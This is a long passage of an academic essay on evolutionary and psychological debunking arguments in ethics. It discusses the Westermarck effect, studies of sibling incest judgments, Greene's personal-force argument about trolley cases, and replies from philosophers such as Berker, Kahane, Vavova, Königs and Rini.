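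Westermarck also thought that the same aversion makes people condemn incest between others. Lieberman and colleagues tested this by asking 186 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rank 19 acts by other people from least to most wrong. The list included smoking marijuana, a husband killing his wife, consensual sex between a brother and sister, and marriage between a brother and sister. The researchers averaged each student's ranks for the two incest items and compared this average with the number of years the student had lived with siblings of the opposite sex, summed across siblings.

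| Students with an opposite-sex sibling | Number | Correlation with years together, ages 0–10 | Correlation with years together, ages 0–18 | Ages 0–18, allowing for genetic relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 112 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Men with a sister | 46 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Women with a brother | 66 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Students who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling tended to judge sibling incest more harshly. Those who had ever lived with one gave it an average rank of 11.5, compared with 9.4 for those who had an opposite-sex sibling but had never lived with them. Years spent living with same-sex siblings had almost no correlation with these judgments (0.01). This counts against the idea that harsher judgments simply come from more traditional families, since those families would also keep same-sex siblings together for longer.

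How closely the siblings were related mattered much less. Relatedness correlated at 0.18 with the severity of the judgment, but this fell to −0.07 once the researchers controlled for years of living together. Among the thirteen students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step- or adoptive siblings, severity correlated at 0.61 with years together. These students knew that the siblings were not blood relatives, yet the years together still seem to have affected their judgments. With so few students, though, the correlation could easily be far from the true value.

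The main results are not very strong either. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction, but the 0.18 for women with brothers still falls short of it. When they analysed all their variables together, years together was the only significant predictor and accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences between students. They also tried to rule out the influence of parents, but they measured parents' general attitude to sexual behaviour as the students perceived it. Parents who are relaxed about sex may still teach their children that incest is unthinkable.

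Later research gives mixed support. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, reported further evidence from siblings that the mind combines cues of kinship into a single estimate for each familiar person. According to Scientific American's *Evolving a Mechanism to Avoid Sex with Siblings*, more than 600 people took part, and some answered questions about altruism towards their siblings instead of about incest. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, reasoned that unhealthy children also reduce the evolutionary fitness of the parents' relatives, so people should oppose inbreeding in their family even when they are not involved. Data from 663 participants fitted this prediction.

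However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a smaller study, found almost the reverse of the 2003 pattern. Years spent with a sibling of the same sex predicted stronger disgust and harsher moral judgment, while years spent with one of the other sex did not. The researchers suggest that pregnancy has a higher fitness cost for a sister than for a brother, so people protect sisters more. This explanation is also evolutionary. An approach that can accommodate both results is hard to refute, which should lower our confidence in any single version of it.

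A 2024 study of behaviour, *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed roughly 1,800 people about their own histories. Those who had grown up in closer proximity to a sibling had lower odds of sibling incest (an odds ratio of 0.83 for each step on the proximity scale), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust at sibling incest. If living together reduces incest by producing disgust, controlling for disgust would hide the effect, so the result is only weak evidence against Westermarck's hypothesis.

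### How much of the condemnation this explains

If Lieberman and colleagues are right, they have explained why some students condemn sibling incest more severely than others, but not why nearly everyone condemns it. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings still placed sibling incest near the middle of a list of wrongs. Lieberman and colleagues describe evolved dispositions as producing predictable departures from a baseline that culture helps to set, whereas Greene's premise 1 is about the baseline.

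The philosopher Nathan Cofnas doubts that the incest taboo is a direct product of an evolved aversion, and he raises two general problems for explanations of this kind. The first, which he calls the representation problem, is to explain how an aversion to sex with people one grew up with became a norm against sex between siblings. The second, the moralization problem, is to explain how not wanting to do something oneself leads to thinking it wrong for other people. Many people who could not bear to eat snails have no moral objection to others eating them. Lieberman and colleagues offer possible answers to the moralization problem, such as empathy with the people in the story, but say that choosing between them is beyond the scope of their study.

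Their findings still allow a more modest debunking argument that needs no controversial moral premise. If two students disagree about how wrong it is for another brother and sister to marry, and the only cause of their disagreement is that one of them lived with her own brother for longer, both should see that something has gone wrong, since nobody thinks that how long she lived with her brother bears on the morality of a stranger's marriage. Like the argument about juries, this one does not show whose verdict is closer to the truth, and it concerns a difference of only about two places in a list of 19. The evolutionary history adds only an explanation of why years of living together would affect the judgment.

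### Where the debunking stops

Berker describes an "argument from evolutionary history" for dismissing deontological intuitions, but not consequentialist ones, as evolutionary by-products adapted to an environment we no longer live in. He again objects that evolution presumably shaped both. Greene once wrote that inclinations that evolved as by-products are unlikely to correspond to an independent moral truth, but his point applies equally to an inclination to count lives.

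Berker adds that our ability to do mathematics and science presumably has an evolutionary basis too. Anyone who rejected every judgment with such a basis would lose the science the argument depends on. Singer hoped to separate moral judgments that come from evolution and culture from those with a rational basis, but a judgment can come from evolution or culture and also have a rational basis.

Joyce and Street have a way to keep their evolutionary arguments from undermining science as well. An ancestor who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge was likely to die, so selection favoured accurate judgments of distance. A moral belief could help someone raise children without being accurate. This distinction would help Singer only if selection favoured accuracy in consequentialist intuitions but not in deontological ones, and Berker does not see how anyone could show this.

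Singer replies that one utilitarian principle escapes the argument because evolution cannot explain it. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended this reply at length, using a principle from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Bruni (2013), in *Experimental moral psychology and its normative implications*, explains that Sidgwick recognised three self-evident moral axioms, which are too general to settle particular cases on their own. One of these, the axiom of benevolence, holds that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from an impartial point of view. Selection can easily explain why people favour themselves, their children and those who return favours. But people who cared for strangers' children as much as their own would have left fewer descendants, so selection should have worked against a belief in impartial benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer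 conclude that people came to accept it by using reason, a general capacity that evolved because it was useful in other ways.

Kahane had already replied to the earlier form of this claim in Singer's work. He imagines a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in his garden. A critic tells the man that his garden is nothing special and that, if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The critic is right that the man draws an arbitrary line, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if an evolutionary explanation undermines our concern for the people close to us, it also undermines the extension of that concern to everybody. Singer may be right that selection does not explain the extension, but this matters little if selection explains the concern that we used reason to extend.

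Benevolence also needs some account of what is good for people. Most utilitarians would begin with pleasure and the absence of pain, but the belief that pain is bad has an evolutionary explanation as obvious as that of almost any belief. Kahane later put this to de Lazari-Radek and Singer as a dilemma. If evolutionary explanations defeat our partiality towards our own families, they also defeat the belief that pain is bad. If that belief can be defended, a defender of partiality may be able to use the same defence.

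A utilitarian might answer that nobody has to trust an inherited belief about pain, because anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad. This is plausible for one's own pain while it lasts, though Street rejects a realist account of the badness of pain as part of her argument. It does less to show that a stranger's pain gives me a reason to act. A parent could also say that her child's importance is as evident to her as the badness of her headache. De Lazari-Radek and Singer may be right that impartial benevolence has a more trustworthy origin than partiality, but that alone does not establish utilitarianism.

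Kahane expects that removing all evolutionary influences from our moral beliefs would leave a view far stranger than any current moral theory. We might even have to stop valuing well-being. He allows that evolution may have influenced some beliefs more than others, in which case we should lose confidence in each in proportion to that influence. Even then, he expects that we would lose confidence in some of our most basic moral beliefs.

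### Having no independent reason, and having reason to think oneself wrong

The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunkers conflate two different objections. One is that we have no reason, independent of moral judgment, to trust our moral judgments. The other is that we have good reason to think those judgments are mistaken.

We have no independent reason to trust moral judgment as a whole, but we have none to trust our senses either, since every test of someone's eyesight relies on somebody seeing or hearing the result. If the lack of such a reason were enough to defeat a belief, we would have to give up almost everything we believe. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, a reply to Street's critics, reports her view that debunking can work only by leading to global scepticism.

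A good reason to think our moral judgments are mistaken would be a problem, but the global debunker cannot give one. She would have to show that evolution led people away from the moral truth, which requires some beliefs about what that truth is. If she sets aside every moral belief, she cannot say whether a disposition to care for one's children is an error or happens to be correct. A selective debunker keeps some moral beliefs, so she can use them to argue that others are mistaken. Greene's argument about incest assumes that present harm matters and that a danger that no longer exists does not, and from this he can infer that the aversion misleads people about the sterilised couple. Anyone who doubts those assumptions has no reason to accept the inference.

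Some realists also use moral assumptions to reply to Street. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection leads people to approve of what helps them and their families survive, and so of things that are in fact somewhat good. Their beliefs agree with the moral truths because both are connected to survival, even though neither produced the other. Philosophers call this a third-factor reply. Erik Wielenberg uses our mental capacities as the third factor. On his account, beings who can reason and reflect have rights because of these capacities, which also enable them to believe that they have rights. So a realist can deny that selection tracks moral truth without calling the agreement between beliefs and truths a coincidence.

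The obvious objection is that these replies assume some of the moral truths in dispute. Darwin, whom Joyce's argument draws on, suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such a female could assume that the good of the hive is what matters, observe that evolution had led her to serve it, and conclude that she was a reliable judge of when to kill a brother. Enoch and Wielenberg can answer, as Vavova would, that nobody can show that any source of belief is reliable without assuming something. I think this is a fair answer to someone who doubts all morality, but it would not persuade someone who doubts only the particular moral truth being assumed.

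A third-factor reply protects some intuitions better than others. Suppose that children's health is good. The aversion to sibling incest then agrees with the moral truth when a couple might have children, as was nearly always the case among our ancestors, but it has no such connection to the moral truth when they cannot. The assumption therefore vindicates the aversion in general but does not answer Greene's argument about the sterilised couple.

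FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, objects to the causal premise instead. If someone believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers because she has followed Euclid's proof, an explanation that mentioned only the evolution of her brain would leave out the most important part, which is that she recognised a good reason for the belief. FitzPatrick thinks the same may be true of the belief that slavery is wrong, and that biology cannot rule this out, because whether there are good moral reasons to recognise is a philosophical question.

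This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that evolution explains morality as a whole. It does less to defend people who condemn the siblings in Haidt's story but can offer only reasons that the story rules out. They may be responding to a good reason that they cannot put into words, but someone would have to say what it is. Hopster similarly thinks that realists who deny the evolutionary premise still have to address the empirical evidence.

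### Kinship and group membership

The sibling studies show that an evolutionary explanation can identify a cue that people respond to without knowing it, which may differ from the feature they would cite. People who condemn sibling incest say that it is wrong because the two are brother and sister. Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together predicted how severely people judged it, and that relatedness did not once they controlled for those years. In their sample of 157 pairs of opposite-sex siblings, years together correlated at 0.71 with relatedness, so the cue is a good proxy for kinship. Kinship in turn was a proxy for the danger to children. Each proxy can fail separately. Adopted siblings live together without being related, and the sterilised couple are related but cannot have children.

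The same kind of explanation applies to group membership. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, Cosmides and Tooby describe our ancestors as living in bands of a few dozen friends, relatives and competitors. They think selection gave people rules for generating moral intuitions in that world, and that cues from it still trigger those rules in nations of millions of strangers. If they are right, people would feel that a fellow member's life counts for more than an outsider's whether or not it does. As with Parfit's example about pain, the fact that most people share the feeling would be poor evidence that group membership matters morally.

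An evolutionary explanation of the intuition that group membership matters would not be evidence that group membership is irrelevant. Greene once argued that we cannot comfortably excuse our neglect of distant children if it is only an accident of evolution. Kahane answers that evolution also explains why we care about nearby children. Someone who gave up every concern that evolution explains would care about nobody, and so would treat everyone alike. The evolutionary explanation shows that the line between insiders and outsiders has a suspect origin, but it gives us no reason to extend concern to outsiders rather than withdraw it from insiders.

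Most of us are already convinced that an outsider's suffering is as bad as an insider's. Given that conviction, an evolutionary account is useful because it explains why so many people feel otherwise and gives us a reason not to treat their feeling as evidence against us. Kinship is a harder case. Selection would have made parents favour their own children whether or not kinship matters morally, but many people who know this and have thought carefully about it still believe that a parent owes her child something she does not owe a stranger's child. An evolutionary account can make their agreement weaker evidence, but it does not settle whether kinship matters in itself or because of the love and dependence that usually go with it.

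## How anyone knows that a feature is irrelevant

Experiments can show that people object more to pushing someone than to dropping him through a trapdoor, but the debunker also needs the irrelevance premise, which says that this difference does not matter morally. Greene says nearly everyone accepts this premise for personal force. Berker largely agrees, but agreement between two opponents is little evidence of what most people think. Bruni accepts that the argument could work if its premises about relevance were uncontroversial, but objects that they are often deeply controversial, citing the claim that spatial distance does not matter as one example.

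### What people say about physical contact

The best available data come from Cushman and colleagues, who asked people to explain verdicts that followed one of their three principles. On a website, 332 people rated 32 short stories, arranged in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway boxcar, while Evan drops a man off one by pulling a lever. The researchers later showed both stories side by side to people who had rated the push as less permissible than the drop, reminded them of their preference and asked them to justify it. They discarded 65 explanations, mostly from people who had misunderstood something, and classified the other 526.

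| How the two stories differed | Reason that fitted the verdicts | Denial of any moral difference | Uncertainty about how to justify the verdicts | Appeal to a slip or to facts not in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 81% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Physical contact or none | 60% | 13% | 4% | 32% |
| Harm as a means or as a side effect | 32% | 17% | 22% | 29% |

The percentages count explanations, not people, because each person could explain up to five pairs. One explanation could fall into several columns. Of the reasons that fitted the verdicts, 95 per cent relied on the principle the pair was designed to test, so more than half of the explanations for contact pairs probably cited contact.

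Cushman and colleagues conclude that people could usually identify contact as the basis of their verdicts but were relatively unwilling to endorse it. One respondent admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". The researchers think that intuition produced such verdicts, and that people identified the feature responsible, and rejected it, only when they had to explain themselves.

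They do not report how many of the people who cited contact went on to defend it. But the table shows that at least 47 per cent of the explanations for contact pairs gave a fitting reason without disowning it, even if every denial came from someone who had also given such a reason. This is not the near-universal agreement that Greene describes.

But the figure of 13 per cent probably understates how many people think contact is irrelevant. The researchers did not ask directly whether contact matters, so they could count only the denials that people volunteered. Some of those who blamed a slip, or assumed facts that were not in the story, may have done so to avoid defending a distinction they did not believe in. The researchers also asked for explanations only from people whose verdicts on Frank and Evan differed. This left out those who rated the two alike, the people most likely to think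 contact is irrelevant.

We also can't treat people's denial that a feature matters as a test of its irrelevance. People denied a moral difference slightly more often for means and side effects than for contact, yet many philosophers defend the distinction between means and side effects as one of the most important in ethics. People defended the distinction between action and omission most readily, but even that result is less clear when researchers change the method. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices in a dilemma together, their approval depended on the total harm and not on whether the agent did or allowed it.

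Researchers can also measure stated relevance by asking people about it directly. James Andow showed people trolley cases and asked whether they agreed with statements such as that the death of an innocent bystander "counts against" pushing him. In one experiment only 72 per cent agreed, though it is hard to see how a death could fail to count. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some people had taken the statement to mean that the push was wrong overall. When he reworded the questions to prevent this, about 90 per cent agreed. Roughly the same proportion could work out which of three people was the shortest.

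A survey about personal force would have to avoid the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks the push is wrong might express her disapproval by agreeing that Joe's use of his own muscles counts against it, whether or not she thinks it does. A researcher would have to explain the difference between a consideration and a final verdict before asking, and should also include a case in which the push is clearly right.

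There is better evidence of agreement that race and nationality are irrelevant than that personal force is. Königs (2020), in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, notes that a preliminary test for a study of moral judgment by Eric Uhlmann and colleagues confirmed that people do not usually consider ethnicity and nationality morally relevant. People may agree just as widely that personal force is irrelevant, but Cushman and colleagues' data do not show this.

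### Whether the debunker has described the right feature

Berker's second worry about the argument from morally irrelevant factors is that the irrelevance premise may stop looking plausible once someone correctly describes what people respond to. He accuses Greene of a "shell game". Greene's early definition of a personal dilemma depended on whether the agent created a new threat, but when he argued that the difference was irrelevant, he described it as whether the harm was "up close and personal". Berker points out that it is much easier to agree that closeness does not matter than to agree that creating a new threat to somebody's life does not matter, since many deontologists think this is what makes the act wrong.

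The research on distance shows how this can go wrong. Singer has argued since 1972 that people have as much reason to help a starving stranger far away as a child drowning in front of them. In an unpublished study, Jay Musen and Greene reported that distance alone weakens people's sense of obligation. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann then traced the effect to other factors that tend to vary with distance, such as how directly the helper learns of the need, whether the victim belongs to her group, and how much good her help would do. Greene replied that at least some of these are irrelevant too. That is fair for group membership, but it surely matters how much good one's help would do. Someone who feels less obliged to give when her gift is less likely to reach anyone is not making a mistake, even if distance itself is irrelevant.

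The same could be true of personal force. People may really be objecting to the agent overriding the man's control of his own body, which many of us would call morally relevant. The trapdoor case is some evidence against this, because the man on the trapdoor has no control over what happens to him either, yet people condemn dropping him less than pushing him.

Berker also thinks that the debunker needs a complete principle stating which features prompt deontological verdicts, and that finding one would be as hard as solving the trolley problem. A debunker with a modest conclusion doesn't need such a principle. If people judge two cases differently, and the cases differ only in an irrelevant feature, she has found an irrelevant influence on their judgments, whatever else they respond to. But it is hard to be sure that the cases differ only in that feature. Pushing the workman with a pole and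 dropping him through a nearby trapdoor come close, though he can resist the pole.

Greene and colleagues' results suggest that people may be responding to a combination of features, since personal force seemed to count only when the agent used it deliberately against the victim. A feature can be neutral in most settings and still matter in one. Raising a hand has no moral significance in itself, but at an auction it commits the bidder to pay. Someone might agree that pushing is neutral in general, since parents push children on swings, and still think that killing a man in order to use his body is worse if it involves pushing him. A survey that asked whether personal force matters in itself might not show whether people think it matters in that combination. Königs adds that intention, the other feature in the combination, is less clearly irrelevant.

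### How the victim is treated

Someone who thinks that force matters in combination with intention should still be able to say why. Even Kamm, who relies on intuitions about cases more than almost any other philosopher, holds that a principle that fits our case judgments must also express "some plausible value or conception of the person or relations between persons". Königs calls this lip service, because in practice Kamm shows relatively little interest in whether her principles do so, but it is a good requirement. It would rule out a principle that made killing worse on Tuesdays, however well that principle fitted people's verdicts.

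Kamm's account of trolley cases concerns how the victim's death is connected with the rescue. In her Lazy Susan case, swinging the five out of the trolley's path to safety kills the bystander. In the footbridge case, the five are no safer until the trolley hits the man. The agent exposes him to a danger that did not threaten him and makes use of what happens to his body. Kamm thinks people have a kind of inviolability that forbids treating them this way even to save a larger number. Whether or not she is right, her account expresses a conception of the person and does not depend on whether the agent's own muscles move the man.

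Kamm's defence therefore supports the intuition that the push is wrong, but not the intuition that opening the trapdoor is any different, since Joe uses the workman's body in both cases. Most of Greene's respondents approved of opening the trapdoor, and on Kamm's account they overlooked what mattered. She and other deontologists who think that the wrong lies in using the man can accept the irrelevance premise about personal force, so accepting it does not commit anyone to consequentialism.

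Someone who defends the different verdicts would have to find a reason in the push itself. The workman might have a stronger complaint against Joe for pushing him than for opening the trapdoor. He dies either way, but he might mind being overpowered, or knowing in his last seconds that another person was forcing him over the edge. Many people would give these complaints some weight, though far less than they give to his death.

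Even a feature with little moral weight can decide a close case. Suppose someone thinks that killing one person to save five is only just permissible. She could consistently approve of the trapdoor and reject the push, because being overpowered is a slight additional wrong that is enough to change the balance. A survey that asks for a yes or a no can turn this slight difference in her reasons into opposite verdicts. So to show that at least one of the two verdicts must be mistaken, the debunker needs the claim that personal force does not matter at all, which is stronger than the claim that it matters much less than a life. I think most people who accept the irrelevance premise have not considered whether they mean the stronger claim.

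### Mattering in itself and mattering as evidence

A feature that does not matter in itself can be evidence of one that does. A barman refuses to serve customers who slur their words because slurring is usually a sign of drunkenness, not because he objects to slurring itself. If he learns that a customer is sober and slurs because of a stroke, he should serve them. Slurred speech is a proxy for drunkenness, so it gives him no further evidence once he knows whether a customer is drunk.

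Let *F* be the proxy and *R* a full description of the features that matter in themselves. An act with *F* is more likely to be wrong than an act without it (P(wrong | *F*) > P(wrong | not *F*)). But given *R*, the proxy makes no difference (P(wrong | *R*, *F*) = P(wrong | *R*)). Relying on *F* therefore makes sense only while some of *R* is unknown.

Personal force might affect verdicts because it is a proxy for the agent's intention, for risk or for the agent's character. These explanations differ in how strong the evidence for them is and in how well they would defend the intuition that personal force matters.

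In ordinary life, force is good evidence that the agent meant to do what he did, because nobody heaves a man over a railing by accident, whereas someone might pull a lever without knowing what it does. But readers of these stories are told what Joe intends, so if they accept that, they learn nothing more about his intention from the push.

Risk may do more to explain the verdicts, since it is hard to write the stories so that readers don't imagine a struggle. Berker suspects that people expect the man to resist and endanger Joe's life too. Greene and colleagues asked how well the plan would work, but their questions may not have measured that fear.

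An act can also be evidence of character. Someone who can throw a terrified man to his death may lack an inhibition that we rely on other people to have. Antisocial traits such as psychopathy predict acceptance of sacrificial harm, according to a page of the online *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, which credits the finding to Bartels and David Pizarro. So people have some reason to be wary of those who approve of such killings. But the finding doesn't show that people who would push are worse than people who would open a trapdoor, because the research compares people who accept sacrificial harm with people who don't.

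Even if it did, this would be a poor defence of the verdict. A surgeon who enjoys cutting people open may be an alarming person and still be right to operate. If respondents rated the push lower because they disliked the sort of man who could do it, they were partly judging Joe rather than his act. An interviewer could distinguish these judgments by asking about Joe and the push separately.

On the proxy view, then, reacting more strongly to personal force is usually sensible, but it is a mistake in a story that settles everything force is evidence of. Few stories do this. The footbridge case, for example, is only a few lines long and asks people to believe that a falling man will certainly stop a trolley. People who do not quite believe this are like the barman before he learns about the stroke, and their sensitivity to force may be reasonable.

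Personal force might also help someone see what matters without being a proxy for it. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, Demaree-Cotton rejects an assumption that debunkers often share with their opponents, including herself in earlier work. The assumption is that if someone would have held a different moral belief had an irrelevant factor been different, a defective process must have produced the belief. She argues that this dependence shows very little about the actual process. Suppose a passenger on the left side of a bus sees a man steal a purse. If she had sat on the right, she would not have believed him guilty. Where she sat has nothing to do with his guilt, but her belief is perfectly good because she formed it by seeing the theft.

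Feltz and May describe a view on which physical contact makes people notice that a victim dies as a means, so the push may help a reader in the way that the passenger's seat helped her. Personal force would then be irrelevant, as the debunker says, but the verdict against the push would still be well founded. Approval of the trapdoor would not be, because the reader who approves has missed that the victim there also dies as a means. Establishing that personal force is irrelevant therefore does not establish that the verdict against the push came from a bad source.

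### Whether general judgments already outrank case judgments

Every argument of this kind uses a general judgment, such as that personal force does not matter, to override judgments about particular cases. Königs asks why the general judgment should take priority. If case judgments have priority, as philosophers associated with Kamm tend to think, the argument fails, because people's verdicts on the push and the trapdoor would be evidence that personal force matters. So the debunker must hold either that general judgments have priority or that neither kind has priority as a rule.

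His objection concerns the view, favoured by Singer and Sidgwick, that general judgments have priority. A deontologist who shares this view never relied on her verdicts about trolleys, so she need not worry much when an experiment shows that they depend on something irrelevant. Singer's argument about famine raises the same difficulty. He holds that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who accepts this principle may already be committed to helping distant strangers, and then neither the story of the drowning child nor any finding about distance adds much.

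Deontologists also have general judgments. Berker lists several complaints against consequentialism, for example that it ignores the separateness of persons or treats people as vats of well-being. Königs thinks that such judgments are plausible independently of any verdict about cases. He calls arguments from irrelevance "at worst counterproductive and at best helpful but not game-changing" (quoted in the lecture slides *Quick Objections to Greene's Argument*).

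Someone who ranks her general judgments above her verdicts about cases knows which should win a conflict, but she may not know that she has one. She may believe that personal force is irrelevant, condemn the push, allow the trapdoor and think that she is responding to some other difference between the cases. The explanations that Cushman and colleagues collected show how easily this could happen. For contact pairs, 10 per cent of the explanations gave a principle that could not account for the person's own verdicts, and almost a third cited a slip or relied on facts that were not in the story. (The coders agreed poorly about the first category, so that figure is rough.) Without an experiment, such a person would not know which of her verdicts her general judgment overrules.

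Many general judgments also depend on judgments about cases. According to Dabbagh, W. D. Ross thought people arrive at principles such as the duty to keep promises by noticing in one situation after another that keeping a promise seems right, and then grasping the general principle. Ross did not compare this to ordinary generalisation, because he thought people who understand the principle can see directly that it is true and no longer need the cases. But if the cases misled someone, she may have grasped the wrong principle, however evident it now seems to her. Ross himself first thought it self-evident that pleasure is intrinsically good, and later thought it self-evident that it is not.

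A deontologist who ranks general judgments first should therefore ask whether hers would have seemed so compelling without the trolley cases. The separateness of persons probably would have, but it is less clear that the principle of double effect would have. Philosophers who reject the ranking have more to learn from experiments. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) rejects three arguments for giving no weight to intuitions about cases, which appeal to disagreement, framing effects and debunking explanations. If these intuitions do have some weight, it matters whether something irrelevant influences them.

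Königs is probably right that none of this will settle the dispute between deontologists and consequentialists. But his objection has less force against someone who uses surveyed verdicts on cases as evidence of what matters morally, because she cannot deny relying on them.

### The regress

Regina Rini (2016) objects to the debunker's judgment that a feature is morally irrelevant. Yeo's *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* explains Rini's objection with an experiment by Liao and colleagues on Thomson's loop case. People's verdicts on the loop case depended on whether they read it first or after another trolley case. A debunker concludes that the process behind these verdicts does not track moral truth, provided that people did not learn something from the earlier case.

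Rini asks how the debunker knows that the order of reading cannot change whether an act is permissible. Rini answers that the debunker must have thought about particular acts and found that she could not accept that one was wrong when read about first but permissible when read about second. Rini compares this with testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. We watch what the cat pounces on, but we have to rely on our own judgment about which things are spiders. Similarly, the debunker has to rely on some moral judgments to show that others are unreliable.

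Applied to personal force, the regress runs:

1. The debunker finds that people's verdicts respond to personal force, and doubts those verdicts because force is irrelevant.
2. To defend the claim that force is irrelevant, she relies on further moral judgments, such as that drowning someone by hand is no worse than drowning him with a machine.
3. These judgments resemble the ones she has just discredited, so she has reason to doubt them too.
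4. To remove the doubt, she has to show that they come from a reliable source, which requires still more moral judgments, and these face the same doubt.

Rini concludes that if this regress never stops, the debunker never gets the grounds she needs. Berker had made a similar point in a note to his 2009 article, where he asked whether scientists should scan the brains of people who judge a feature irrelevant, then the brains of people who assess the features behind that judgment, and so on.

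Some debunking arguments avoid the regress because they do not depend on a judgment of moral irrelevance. Yeo's example is Elizabeth O'Neill's argument against relying on sympathy. People attribute less pain to outsiders than to members of their own group, and they sympathise with robots that feel nothing. Sympathy is therefore a poor guide to who is in pain, and people who rely on it will misjudge acts whose morality depends on who is in pain. A debunker of the footbridge intuition could similarly try to show that people misjudge the chance that the push will work. This would show that they have made a factual error, but it would not show that force is morally irrelevant.

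Yeo also suggests that a debunker can rely on conceptual intuitions, which are about morality in general rather than whether a particular act is right. One is that the moral truth about a case does not depend on when someone reads about it. Rini had anticipated this appeal and argued that, as a purely conceptual matter, the moral truth could turn out to depend on order, just as the truth of some pairs of statements about what would have happened seems to depend on their order. Yeo's other example, which Rini did not anticipate, is that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some nonmoral respect. If this is true, the order in which people read cases cannot affect whether an act is permissible, because the act described is the same each time.

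Whoever is right about order, this kind of intuition does not help with personal force. The push and trapdoor cases differ in a nonmoral respect, and the principle does not settle whether that difference matters. The same is true of nationality, kinship and race. A tester can appeal to the concept of morality to defend the claim that rewording a story without altering its facts should not change the verdict, but she needs a moral judgment to claim that a change in the facts should not change it.

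*Quick Objections to Greene's Argument* uses a reconstruction of Greene's argument that needs no moral premises. Its premises are that fast mental processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that philosophers rely on such processes when they rely on claims they have not inferred from others. The slides conclude that philosophers who aim at knowledge cannot use uninferred claims about particular cases, or debatable principles, as premises. They also reject Rini's claim that nobody can call a process unreliable at tracking moral truth without making moral judgments. But this argument cannot establish that a particular feature is irrelevant. If the irrelevance of personal force is itself a debatable principle, the argument even rules out using it as a premise.

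The debunker who keeps her moral premise can give a better answer by resisting the third step. The doubt spreads to the judgments she relies on only if they are similar enough to the ones she discredits. The judgment that force doesn't matter in itself is general, and people can hold it calmly even when their reaction to a case conflicts with it, as did the respondent who felt fooled by the man-pushing. Some evidence also suggests that judgments of relevance are more stable than verdicts. Andow varied the order of his cases and found little or no effect on what people said counted for or against an act, while order did affect verdicts in Liao and colleagues' study. But Andow's statements were about deaths, and judgments about a more disputed feature might be less stable.

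A psychological cause also isn't enough to make a judgment suspect. Cushman and Young trace even the distinction between action and omission, which people readily defend, to nonmoral ways the mind represents acts. That alone is no reason to give up the distinction. The judgment that force is irrelevant must have causes too, but the debunker has to worry about them only if someone shows that they are bad ones.

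The regress would also do little to help a defender of the footbridge intuition. The debunker's own judgments were supposed to be doubtful because they resemble the verdicts she had discredited. If her argument against those verdicts fails, the resemblance is no longer a reason to doubt her judgments. And if people may not use any moral judgment until they have shown that its source is reliable, the defender may not use the intuition that pushing is wrong.

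A judgment about relevance can still have a bad source. Suppose the citizens of a rich country say, when asked directly, that a foreigner's life matters less than a compatriot's. They benefit from this belief, and people elsewhere would favour their own compatriots instead, so a debunker has good reason to doubt their answer even though it is general and considered. By contrast, hardly anyone gains by believing that personal force is irrelevant, though a philosopher who hopes to refute deontology might.

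## How much doubt the argument creates, and about which judgment

If people judge pushing someone with a pole and dropping him through a trapdoor differently because of personal force, and personal force does not matter morally, then anyone who condemns the push but allows the trapdoor has made a mistake. These premises don't settle which verdict they should give up, or how much confidence they should lose in their other judgments.

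### Too sensitive to the push, or not sensitive enough to the killing

The philosophers Kumar and Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, argue that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to reconcile people's opposing verdicts on trolley cases but does not debunk deontology. Bruni quotes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People's deontological verdict on the footbridge case responds to personal harm.
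2. Their consequentialist verdict on the switch case responds to impersonal harm.
3. The difference between personal and impersonal harm is morally irrelevant.
4. So at least one of the two verdicts is unwarranted.

A person can accept this conclusion and either approve of both acts or condemn both. Perhaps he is too sensitive to force when he thinks about the push or, as Greene himself allows, not sensitive enough to the killing when he thinks about the switch.

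Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give an example much like Greene's about juries. They cite a study by Shai Danziger and colleagues in which judges granted parole to about 65 per cent of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one, so the judges may be too harsh when hungry or too lenient after eating. Kumar and May add that a debunker should not rely on a single study. A researcher could at least look for further evidence about parole, for instance by counting how many of the prisoners released after meals offended again, but nobody can check the footbridge verdict in a similar way.

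A person can still choose between his verdicts if he was already surer of one of them. Kumar and May imagine a man called Frank who condemns dog fighting, accepts factory farming, and discovers that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him. If he has more independent reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming acceptable, he should change his mind about factory farming. Likewise, someone who is surest that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong should also condemn dropping him through a trapdoor, while someone who is surest that saving five lives justifies taking one should accept the push. Bruni points out that a deontologist can agree with utilitarians that the switch and footbridge cases have the same answer, but hold that the answer is to let the five die.

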